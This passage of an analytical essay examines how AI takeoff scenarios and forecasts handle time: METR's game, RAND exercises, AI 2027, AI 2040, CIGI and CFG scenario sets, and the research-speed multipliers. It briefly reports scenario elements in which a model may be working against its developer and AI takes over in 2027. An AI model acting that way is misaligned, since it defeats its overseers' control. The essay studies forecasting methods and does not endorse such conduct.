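These are guesses about two imaginary days, and Kwa warns that the players may have overestimated how much they would finish. Other teams could get very different results. METR's researchers were evaluating AI rather than building it, and Kwa suggests a separate game about AI research to inform models of takeoff.

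The reasons for the modest speed-up are probably more reliable than the number. The AI could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on tasks such as improving a well-defined score, so the researchers had to plan their days around having a suitable task ready by evening. It also made sense to have the AI try the top three ideas at once instead of only the best one. That made projects harder to track, and one player spent the second day just trying to understand what his colleagues' agents had built.

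Some of the delays in the 42-day project Kwa sketched after the game depend on METR alone having better AI. The project includes 14 days for an AI company to review the findings before publication and 10 days of waiting for access to an unreleased model. A company whose staff had the same AI as METR might finish the review and grant access sooner. Another 10 days are for further training of public models, which better AI would not obviously shorten. Kwa expects competition to put enormous pressure on some organisations to speed up their reviews. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested that AI could predict reviewers' comments and survey results, so that researchers could improve a draft before asking anyone to read it.

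### Whether a fixed AI leads to institutional answers

Players who cannot change the technology may look for solutions in what they can change, such as who investigates an attack, which allies to call and how the government buys software. A critic could therefore argue that RAND's format leads players to institutional solutions whatever the problem is.

The published results fit this criticism fairly well. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted faster ways to attribute attacks, better coordination with the companies that make robots, and a back channel to China. In Viral Uplift, the top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The European officials wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and public funding and procurement emerged from the exercises as ways to get more information from developers.

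Many of these answers predate modern AI. After the 1995 cyber exercises, Molander and colleagues recommended that someone in the president's office take charge, that the government assess its vulnerabilities, and that it work closely with industry. Players had struggled to tell who was attacking and to hold a coalition together. Since exercises about such different technologies led to such similar advice, the details of the technology probably explain little of it.

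That does not prove that fixed capability is the cause, because the exercises have other things in common. Officials and policy analysts play officials, and they bring officials' habits with them. RAND's researchers also set out to learn which capabilities the government lacks and which "playbooks", or prepared response plans, it should write. Officials who discuss a crisis to answer those questions will tend to produce a list of plans.

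The nuclear exercises are some evidence against the charge. Nuclear technology did not advance during those crises either, yet many participants wanted new hardware. Millot and colleagues report strong support for conventional weapons and for defences that could limit the damage from a small nuclear arsenal. The Air Force paid for the study, which may have encouraged such answers. But the teams also went back months or years to "the day before", when they still had time to develop and buy new weapons.

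The time available within the crisis may therefore matter more than whether AI improves. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted plans for international cooperation ready beforehand because they thought it would be hard to arrange on the scenario's short timeline. If the second turn came ten weeks later instead of one, diplomats might be able to arrange cooperation during the crisis, with the same AI. The story doesn't require investigators to identify the attackers in one week rather than ten, so this part of the pace is preset.

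RAND could test this criticism by running the same crisis with similar players and giving some groups better technology. Smith and colleagues propose something similar, with future runs in which players might be able to attribute the attack quickly or the government might have already invested in protecting infrastructure. If those players still ask mainly for committees and contact lists, fixed capability is probably not the reason for those requests.

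RAND defends the exercises mainly as preparation for officials, not as forecasts. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are so large and uncertain that the US government will probably respond to one crisis after another rather than rely mainly on policy made in advance, so it should practise. A fixed script is good enough for much of this practice. If an exercise shows that officials don't know whether the government can shut down a fleet of infected robots, they should find out, regardless of whether the next big advance in AI is three months or three years away.

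This defence is less convincing when officials use the results to decide what to build first. Preparations take time, and their value depends on what AI can do when they are ready. Suppose a new attribution unit takes two years to set up. At the rate Kwa expected, AI time horizons would by then be roughly 40 to 300 times as long as when the work began, and a unit designed for the AI in the original exercise might be of little use. To rank such projects, officials need a view of how fast AI will improve, which the exercises cannot provide.

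Girven seems to expect more from them than that. He writes that repeated runs show how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates. Players can't respond to acceleration in a scenario with fixed AI, so to measure this effect RAND would have to compare scenarios that differ only in speed. He also lists the ability to act on "compressed timescales" among the needs that emerged from Two Moonshots. Players had good reason to want it, since in the script China was trying to reach AGI within a year.

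## Dates and time-steps in written scenarios

A scenario writer can spend ten pages on a week or one sentence on a decade, because a written scenario has no players to keep on schedule. Most writers use either a chronicle, which starts near the present and moves forward one period at a time, or a target-year set, which describes several possible worlds at a single date.

A chronicle commits its author to a pace, because readers can count the months between dated events. But it usually follows one path, so readers can't see how much earlier or later the author thinks each event might come. A target-year set covers a wider range of outcomes, but it can leave out how the world reached each one and how fast it was still changing on the chosen date.

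### Chapters that shorten to months

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a chronicle. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI models each help build the next. The company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by August, and superintelligence by December. The AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many cheap copies. The story splits after October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest model may be working against the company. OpenBrain slows down in one ending and keeps racing in the other.

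Each chapter covers part of a year until the end of 2026, and a single month after that. The approximate word counts below cover the main text up to the split, excluding explanatory boxes and notes. "Early", "mid" and "late" are counted as four months each.

| Chapters | Time per chapter | Words | Words per calendar month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | Four months | 220 | 55 |
| Late 2025 | Four months | 760 | 190 |
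| Early 2026 | Four months | 265 | 66 |
| Mid 2026 | Four months | 450 | 113 |
| Late 2026 | Four months | 215 | 54 |
| January to March 2027 | One month | 1,050 | 350 |
| April to June 2027 | One month | 1,040 | 347 |
| July to September 2027 | One month | 2,185 | 728 |
| October 2027 | One month | 535 | 535 |

The story averages about 78 words per month for 2026 and about 480, six times as many, for 2027 up to the split. Most of the story therefore covers less than a year.

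The speed-up of AI only partly explains why the chapters cover shorter periods. In the story, AI help makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 10 times as fast in June 2027 and 50 times as fast in September. Dividing the words per calendar month by these speeds gives about 44 words for each month of research at ordinary human speed in early 2026, 21 in June 2027 and 17 in September, so each page covers more research as the story goes on.

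The longer chapters of AI 2027 mostly describe people's decisions. The shortest chapter, at 210 words, covers June 2027, when OpenBrain makes about a year of progress in a month. The longest cover August, when the White House and Beijing work out what the new AI means for them, and September, when OpenBrain's safety team has to decide whether it can trust its model.

After the split, the race ending of *AI 2027* has chapters for November and December 2027, then one for all of 2028 and one for 2029. The steps become longest just after superintelligence arrives, when AI should be changing the world fastest. *AI 2027* acknowledges that by this stage it is guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than the best humans, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. There may also be less to narrate month by month once humans no longer make the important decisions.

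### What the dates do and don't claim

The dates in *AI 2027* become more precise just as its authors become less sure of their forecast, even though readers often take a precise date as a sign of confidence. The authors consider the forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the later part, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The monthly chapters begin in 2027, when AI in the scenario starts to change those trends by doing more of the research.

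The year in the title is also easy to misread. The announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

A forecast's mode and median can be years apart. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later, with no single later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI comes later, and the median is 2030. A chronicle needs one date for each event, and the mode is a defensible choice, but many people see the title and never see the rest of the distribution.

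Long time-steps can also make a story look slower than its authors expect events to be. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain seems to release a new model about every eight months. The authors write in a note that they expect faster releases in practice and left out the smaller ones for brevity. A reader who measured progress by counting models would underestimate it, because the early chapters are short and far apart.

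### Writing one period at a time

*AI 2027* was written forward from the present, one period at a time, by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". The first period ran up to mid-2025, and later periods were added until the scenario reached an ending. The draft was then thrown away and the process started again, many times. No particular ending was planned, and the more hopeful one was written only after the race ending was finished.

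Writing a scenario one step at a time is a good way to avoid a common fault of fiction, in which the author picks an ending and arranges events to reach it. However, small errors can build up. If each month's progress were 10% too large and the errors compounded, the total would be about 2.6 times too large after ten months. The total could equally be too small. Starting again gives some protection, because on the second attempt the authors know where the path leads and can ask whether all of it is believable.

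Kokotajlo had used almost the same method before, with longer steps. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. Yearly steps left room for quiet periods. In the scenario's 2024, nobody trains a substantially bigger model and excitement about AI fades. In 2026, AI assistants finally become useful, but the economy grows no faster than before.

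*What 2026 looks like* was the beginning of a forecast similar to *AI 2027*, though it sounds much slower. In a later comment, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished draft of 2027 had AI taking over that year, with the most extreme changes following by about 2029. He stopped at 2026 because he found the takeover difficult to write and wanted to publish the rest. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI to take more than 20 years had found the published part about right, without noticing what it was leading to.

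Readers mistook the story for a gradual one because it ended before the fast part. The step length had little to do with their mistake. A chronicle's last date can therefore matter as much as the spacing of its chapters.

The predictions for individual years in "What 2026 Looks Like" held up fairly well. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 totally correct. The share that were totally wrong rose from one in nine for 2022 to five in sixteen for 2024, much as one would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before.

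Kokotajlo put some events in the wrong year. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Collier (2026) points out that he placed the struggle between the United States and China over chips in 2024, two years late. He expected an AI that played the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2025, but one arrived in 2022. He made the opposite error with chip factories, which companies built more slowly than he expected. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He was better at predicting the next step in the technology than at predicting how long it would take.

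He also suggested comparing the two scenarios by technological transitions instead of years. *What 2026 looks like* goes from AI that predicts text to AI that generates it, then to AI that reasons in writing, and then to agents. That is three transitions in five years, or one every 20 months. For *AI 2027* he listed four transitions in about two and a half years, or one every seven or eight months: large organisations of agents, models that keep learning, new architectures and the intelligence explosion. The count is loose, since anyone could split or merge the items, but it doesn't depend on chapter length.

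### Whether short steps create a belief in speed

Kokotajlo's work suggests that short time-steps mainly express a belief he already held. In 2021, when his median date for AGI was around 2029, he used yearly steps and still reached a takeover in 2027. He has described the trends behind *What 2026 looks like* as a skeleton and the story as the flesh on it. The dates in *AI 2027* also rest on separate calculations, so rewriting it in yearly chapters would not move superintelligence to a later year.

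Retelling a monthly scenario in yearly steps would change how the takeoff looks, but probably wouldn't make it seem slower. In the yearly version, one chapter would open with AI that does most of a research engineer's job and close with superintelligence, which many readers would find absurd. The monthly version spreads the same change over a dozen chapters, each a modest advance on the one before. Short steps may do more to make a story's speed easier to accept than to make the story faster.

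Kokotajlo sees this as one of the benefits of writing scenarios. He told Collier that people sometimes dismiss a possibility as crazy, then work through it and find that each step makes sense. He added that the reverse also happens, when a writer can't fix the holes in the plot. Both are reasonable ways to learn. But Kokotajlo acknowledges that each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. It also makes the story easier to imagine. A writer who finds every step convincing still has to ask how likely it is that all of them will happen on schedule.

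Writing a scenario can change its author's mind. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists views that one co-author revised while working on the scenario. One was that AI will frighten people with its hacking before it frightens them with biological weapons. That change concerns the order of events, and it doesn't show that monthly chapters led anyone to expect faster progress.

A stronger reason to suspect that the format affects the pace is that some speeds are easier to write about. *What 2026 looks like* quotes the AI-safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to describe the world economy in every year until an intelligence explosion. He said he did not know how to write a consistent path "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff".

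Slow paths may be hard to write because they contain some contradiction, such as AI that can do research but somehow doesn't speed it up, or because so much else changes along the way. In a takeoff that lasts nine months, the author can keep the same president, the same chip factories and nearly the same laws. Over fifteen years, the author must fit together several elections, a changing labour market and at least one recession. RAND's crisis exercises simplify matters by holding AI fixed while institutions respond, whereas a very fast takeoff keeps institutions nearly fixed while AI advances.

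If slow scenarios are hard to write because they take more work, then a shortage of detailed ones is only weak evidence about whether slow takeoffs are likely. Shlegeris's remark alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. People who expect a slow takeoff could help answer this by trying to write a scenario of one in the same detail and reporting where they got stuck.

### A slower path from the same team

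The AI Futures Project has since written a longer chronicle itself, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It describes what they think governments should do, and they stress that it is not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

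The Plan A scenario goes year by year. Each country tracks the other's AI chips and inspects its data centres. Companies keep training better models under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when they stop with models about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then work on how to make a superintelligence safe.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote much of *AI 2027* in a livelier style, explains why the scenario sets a delay of a decade or two. Going too fast risks losing control of AI, but going too slowly is also dangerous because arms-control agreements tend to collapse after a few decades at most. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that China could hide about 1.5% of its computing power, and that a secret project using it would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms also keep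 improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous system on university equipment, which no inspector would find.

This part of the timetable does well on the test of running the same events at a different speed, because the length of the delay affects whether the plan works. At ten times the speed, the ten-year delay would last one year, which is the rushed transition the plan is meant to prevent. At half the speed, it would last twenty years, long enough for a hidden project to succeed. Someone who thinks the hidden project would need thirty years has a clear reason to argue for a longer delay.

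The timing of the story's end has a much weaker basis. In 2040, soon after the scenario's governments trust their AIs with control of nuclear weapons, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that this is "just for narrative flow". By then the dangers of delay have mostly passed, and he thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should let them have it. The date in the title is therefore partly a narrative choice, and the intelligence explosion could come sixty years later without upsetting the plan.

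Most economists would call the pace of Plan A explosive, even though it is the slow version of events, with yearly chapters and a distant date. It includes a payment to every American that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The payment therefore grows 64-fold in two years, or eightfold from one chapter to the next. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

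The 2040 date doesn't mean that the team now expects advanced AI much later. In the same interview, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research, and the authors put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5% to 20%. Comparing *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* as two forecasts would wrongly suggest that the team had pushed superintelligence back by thirteen years.

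AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* follows a ten-year delay through every year but gives less space to longer ones. One alternative, Plan S, would aim for a delay of more than 25 years. In an online discussion, a co-author said that he had written the alternatives in less detail and let them trail off without a definite outcome. He still considers Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better. But because readers get only a sketch of the longer delay, they are likely to find the ten-year version more practical, whatever its merits.

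### Several worlds at one date

Scenario sets built around a target year take less work to write, because the author doesn't have to fill in every year. CIGI's workshop with the Canadian government gave about 30 participants five possible paths for AI up to 2030. In these, AI stalls near its current level, improves and then plateaus, keeps improving quickly without yet matching humans, accelerates to AGI, or goes beyond AGI to superintelligence.

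The authors picked 2030 "for the sake of this exercise" and explain that 2027 or 2035 would have worked too. They think a different date would only change how likely each level of AI is. They draw a curve to each level and suggest what might explain its shape, such as natural bottlenecks or AI doing AI research, but they don't date any events along the way.

They are right that AI could reach any of the five levels sooner or later. But the date also affects the world around the AI. CIGI expects that if AI stopped improving in 2026, the spread of existing systems would still transform society over the following years. A stalled world in 2035 would have had five more years of that than one in 2030. Likewise, a society that has lived with superintelligence for five years would presumably differ a great deal from one that got it last month.

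A single date also groups together worlds that move at very different speeds. A world where superintelligence arrives in January 2028 falls into the same category as one where it arrives in December 2030, although governments in the second have almost three more years to prepare. A world where it arrives in January 2031 falls into a lower category. Only the one-month difference changes the category, although the difference of almost three years matters far more to a government deciding what to do now.

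CIGI's choice of final scenarios shows this problem. It combined the five levels of AI with two degrees of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, and selected five of the 30 combinations. It treated the plateau and continued fast progress as more or less interchangeable, because people living on a plateau could not be sure that a breakthrough wasn't about to end it. That is true, but a plan that suits a lasting plateau could be useless a year later if AI is still improving quickly, so a change soon after 2030 could overturn the advice drawn from the scenario.

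CIGI also left out the case where AI has reached AGI but not superintelligence. CIGI thinks AGI would be a brief stage, because developers could immediately run many fast copies of it. That may be right, but the length of this stage is one of the main disputes about takeoff. Omitting the case assumes the stage will be short and leaves workshop participants with no scenario in which to discuss a long period with human-level AI.

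The set still isn't slow, since superintelligence exists by 2030 in three of the five final scenarios. CIGI chose extreme cases partly because they are more challenging and people tend to neglect them, so the proportion doesn't show how likely CIGI thinks superintelligence is.

The UK Government Office for Science also chose 2030 for its AI scenarios. According to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the British set relies on morphological analysis, which CFG also used. Designers list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values, and look for combinations that make sense together. The technique is good at finding scenarios the designers would not have thought of. However, it tests whether conditions can exist together, not whether there is time to reach them.

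Two of CIGI's scenarios include a controllable superintelligence by 2030, even though the authors consider such control highly unlikely if superintelligence comes soon. They kept these scenarios because some companies and politicians hope for that outcome. A set of scenarios can include a controlled superintelligence as one cell in a grid, but the writer of a chronicle would have to choose a month in which someone solved the control problem and explain how they did it so quickly.

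### Speed as an axis

CFG's *The future of AI* sorts five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and by whether one developer or several dominate. Each scenario unfolds in dated periods up to about 2029 and has two endings. CFG also lists the assumptions behind each speed. In the gradual scenario Plateau, for example, developers run out of good training data and investors lose interest.

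This is clearly better than a set of scenarios that all share one unstated speed, because a reader who doubts the shortage of data knows which scenario to doubt. It also lets policymakers try the same policy in a fast scenario and a gradual one. If they can make it work in only one, they know that speed matters to their decision.

The axis is coarse, though. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) uses nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations before the designers discard any, but the threshold in the question about automated research is only a threefold speed-up. OpenBrain passes roughly that point in January 2027, so almost all of the takeoff in *AI 2027* would count as a single "yes". CFG considered a separate question about a sudden takeoff, from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, but dropped it from the core list on the grounds that such a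 jump would mostly affect the chance of AI having the wrong goals. That is a surprisingly narrow view of speed, since a government with a month to react would also struggle with almost every other problem.

The gradual end of the axis has a similar gap. Progress levels off in all of its worlds, so none of them covers steady improvement that reaches AGI in, say, 2040, though by 2029 that might be hard to tell from a plateau.

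Time-steps often follow the plot, and the dated periods in CFG's Plateau are another example. In the calmer ending, a single period runs from mid-2027 to early 2029, while AI companies lose money and ordinary people get used to the tools they have. The other ending divides about two years into five periods. In it, a new model is better than expected, but most of the extra periods deal with hackers, disinformation and new laws. A reader who judged the speed of AI progress by the spacing of the dates would overestimate the difference between the two endings.

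The Centre for Future Generations also made speed harder to study separately by ruling out scenarios with an escalating AI arms race between the United States and China but no automated research. It thought governments would not give AI such priority unless research was accelerating. That may be a sensible guess, but it means worlds with an arms race are always fast, so a planner who compares them with the gradual worlds can't tell which problems come from the rivalry and which from the speed.

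## Research-speed multipliers and growth curves in the AI 2027 supplements

The Centre for Future Generations reduces the speed of automated research to a yes-or-no question, while the technical supplements to *AI 2027* estimate how much faster research becomes at each stage and convert those estimates into dates. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates that superintelligence follows about a year later, with wide error margins. A companion forecast estimates when the superhuman coder arrives. Both came out with the scenario in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced them that December. They are still worth examining because they contain the numbers behind the scenario's pace and anyone can redo the calculations.

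The takeoff forecast leaves out growth in the computing power used to train models, so all progress comes from better algorithms and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this focus because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

### Four milestones, with two numbers for each

An AI counts as a superhuman coder only if the company can run 30 agents per human researcher on 5% of its computing power, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for the whole research job, including deciding which experiments to run.

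A *superintelligent AI researcher* is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading AI company. The gap is a ratio, so doubling it means squaring it. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, this AI is worth nine of the best, even before counting its speed. Superintelligence means meeting roughly this standard on every cognitive task.

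Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate the *human-only years* between milestones, meaning the time human researchers would need to get from one to the next without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. They also estimate the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI help brings as much progress as five weeks without it.

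| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027, assumed | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

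The medians add up to 118 human-only years. Without AI help, researchers who started in March 2027 would finish in about 2145.

### How 118 years become ten months

Suppose that a stage needs *H* human-only years of progress, and that the multiplier rises exponentially from *a* at the start to *b* at the end. After *h* human-only years of progress, the multiplier is

m(h) = a × (b/a)^(h/H)

At a multiplier of *m*, one human-only year of progress takes 1/*m* calendar years. Adding up all the pieces from *h* = 0 to *h* = *H* gives the calendar time for the stage:

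T = ∫ dh/m(h) = H(1 − a/b) / (a ln(b/a))

Between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, *H* is 4 and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. *T* is therefore 4 × 0.8 / (5 × 1.61), or about 0.40 years. Reaching the superintelligent AI researcher takes another 0.30 years, and superintelligence another 0.16. The total is 0.85 years, or about ten months.

This illustration adds up medians, whereas the authors' simulation drew the human-only years at random from their ranges and gave median stages of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Its first stage is shorter mainly because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. That chance lowers the stage's median from 4 human-only years to about 3.4, which the formula converts to 0.34 calendar years. A few extremely long outcomes can also make the median total differ from the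 sum of the stage medians. The three simulated medians sum to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is thirteen months after the superhuman coder.

The formula is still good enough to show what happens when the multipliers change.

| Multiplier | Coder to AI researcher | AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | Total |
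|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 0.85 years |
| Half as large throughout | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| As published, but never above 100 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| As published, but never above 10 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Stays at 5 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 19 | 24 |

The very high multipliers, which readers probably find hardest to believe, have little effect on the timeline. Capping the multiplier at 1,000 adds about three days, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story would go basically the same with such a cap. About 80% of the human-only years come after the superintelligent AI researcher, but less than a fifth of the calendar time does. Nearly half of the calendar time goes on the first four human-only years, when the multiplier is still between 5 and 25. A sceptic who argues for a decade-long takeoff therefore has to claim that the multiplier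 gets stuck somewhere near 10, not just that 2,000 is absurd.

The stages get shorter because the multipliers mostly grow faster than the human-only years. Each stage needs about five times as many human-only years as the one before, while the multiplier grows fivefold, then tenfold, then eightfold. If research became harder more quickly than AI became better at it, the same format would produce a takeoff that slowed down. At the top of the published range, the last stage needs a million human-only years, which would take about 1,700 calendar years at the published multipliers. The format therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. The outcome depends mostly on the numbers that go into it, so it matters where they came from.

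### Where the multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up far less, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They estimated the overall speedup by guessing how faster coding would affect research in other ways and multiplying the guesses together. Switching most of the company's chips to whichever project is most urgent makes research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments multiplies the speed by another 1.2 to 2, as does wasting less computing power on bugs. More elaborate experiments multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5, while blind spots shared by all copies of the coder could reduce it by up to a fifth. The product is 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5, which they called "just a guess".

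For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on two other estimates, 26 and 24. That is sensible, but it casts doubt on their estimate of 5, which comes from the method that gave 417. They acknowledge this as a reason 5 might be too high.

The estimate of 26 begins with a company whose researchers work 30 times as fast, so they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI-safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would leave them working at 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies probably needs more computing power, and extrapolated that a thirtieth would leave researchers at 22%. (Their formula gives 26%, which makes little difference.) Thirty times 22% is about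 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI lack the diversity of a human team.

Without the reduction from 60% to 40%, the 7 would have been 14 and the final estimate about 50. The adjustment was reasonable and made the forecast slower, but it shows how much one judgement can change the estimate.

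The estimate of 24 comes from an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined 30 copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast, and guessed how much faster AI would progress overall. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered progress from both bigger training runs and software. They then multiplied the result by 2.5 because superhuman AI researchers are as good as the best human ones.

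The same five people also estimated the separate causes of the speed-up, such as debugging experiments before running them. Those estimates multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate. Multiplying guesses about parts seems to inflate the total, which is another reason to be wary of the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder.

The estimates of 26 and 24 both include the factor of 2.5, so their closeness, which surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, is no evidence that this factor is right. The factor comes from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asked how many times as fast research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one, and 2.5 is the square root of their median answer, 6.25.

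The higher multipliers also depend on estimates from the same eight people, who attributed a factor of 3.25 to *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so its multiplier is 10 × 25 = 250. The multiplier for superintelligence is higher by a further factor of 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland first calculated a larger figure, then reduced it to allow for diminishing returns.

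A multiplier based on the hunches of eight of the forecasters' acquaintances is closer to a chosen speed than a measured one. Better data would have been hard to find in early 2025, since none of the systems being forecast existed. The AI 2027 supplements call their surveys informal and show almost every step, so outsiders can check them. A disclaimer added in December 2025 states that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

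The published ranges also leave out uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation varied the human-only years enormously but kept the multipliers fixed, because the authors ran out of time to model uncertainty about them. The 80% range for superintelligence, from June 2027 to after 2100, therefore doesn't include this uncertainty. The estimate of 26 alone had a 90% range of 8 to 139. With 8 in place of 25, and 250 and 2,000 scaled down to match, the formula gives a takeoff of about two years. With 139, it gives less than four months.

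### Other forecasters, same format

Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch answered some of the same questions. They hadn't written the scenario, as a reply in *Comments on AI 2027* points out, so they didn't need to make their answers fit its story.

FutureSearch's median time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in AI 2027. For the next stage, from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher, FutureSearch estimated that humans alone would need 11.5 years, compared with 19 in AI 2027, but that the stage would take a full calendar year rather than 0.3. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that FutureSearch expected AI to make research about 12 times as fast during this stage, while AI 2027's figures imply about 60 times. FutureSearch apparently thought that the remaining research was easier and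 that AI would help with it much less.

The forecasters' 90th percentile for this stage was 2.1 years, compared with 56 years in the authors' simulation. So the forecasters expected a slower takeoff in the typical case, but the authors, despite their fast scenario, left more room for it to take decades.

FutureSearch also contributed to the companion forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) preferred a method that begins when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters then estimate how long it will take to close seven gaps between doing well on this test and doing real work at an AI company, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. At the 2024 rate of progress, the median estimates for the gaps sum to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland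 and 75 for FutureSearch.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 months | 16 months | 12.7 months |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Company-specific skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Of the three forecasts, FutureSearch's was the most optimistic about longer tasks, the gap with the best data. It predicted slower progress on everything else, especially on working without feedback and on unforeseen difficulties. After allowing for influences outside the models, the median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. These medians are five years apart even though the forecasts addressed the same questions, and *AI 2027* uses the early end of the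 range.

### What AI might not be able to speed up

Many critics thought that multipliers in the hundreds were impossible in principle. They appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *f* of the work can't be sped up, and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. With *f* at 10%, the limit is 10, however large *s* gets. With *f* at 1%, it is 100. Those are the two caps in the table of takeoff times, so on this argument everything depends on whether the stubborn part of research is nearer a tenth of the work or a hundredth.

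Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law doesn't apply so simply, because AI could change which work needs doing. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. If AI chose much better experiments, each one would teach researchers more, and the pace of progress could still more than double.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* accepts that choosing better experiments can make up for some slow steps, but not for all of them. Companies also have to collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety, and better experiment choices do little to speed up any of these. A multiplier of 2,000 is almost impossible if even one task stays slow. The essay adds that AI will probably develop good judgement about experiments late, after it has become good at carrying them out.

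In the comments, the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the milestones exclude this problem by definition. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the best human's whole job 30 times as fast, so no large part of the job can stay at human speed. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* concedes the point and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law limits progress once AI reaches each milestone.

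The forecast still has to account for the slow tasks. If lacking one difficult skill keeps an AI from counting as a superhuman researcher, then building such a researcher is harder than the name suggests, and four human-only years may be too few, as the follow-up essay also concludes. Greenblatt thought the published multipliers were too high and the human-only years somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than in the forecast, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

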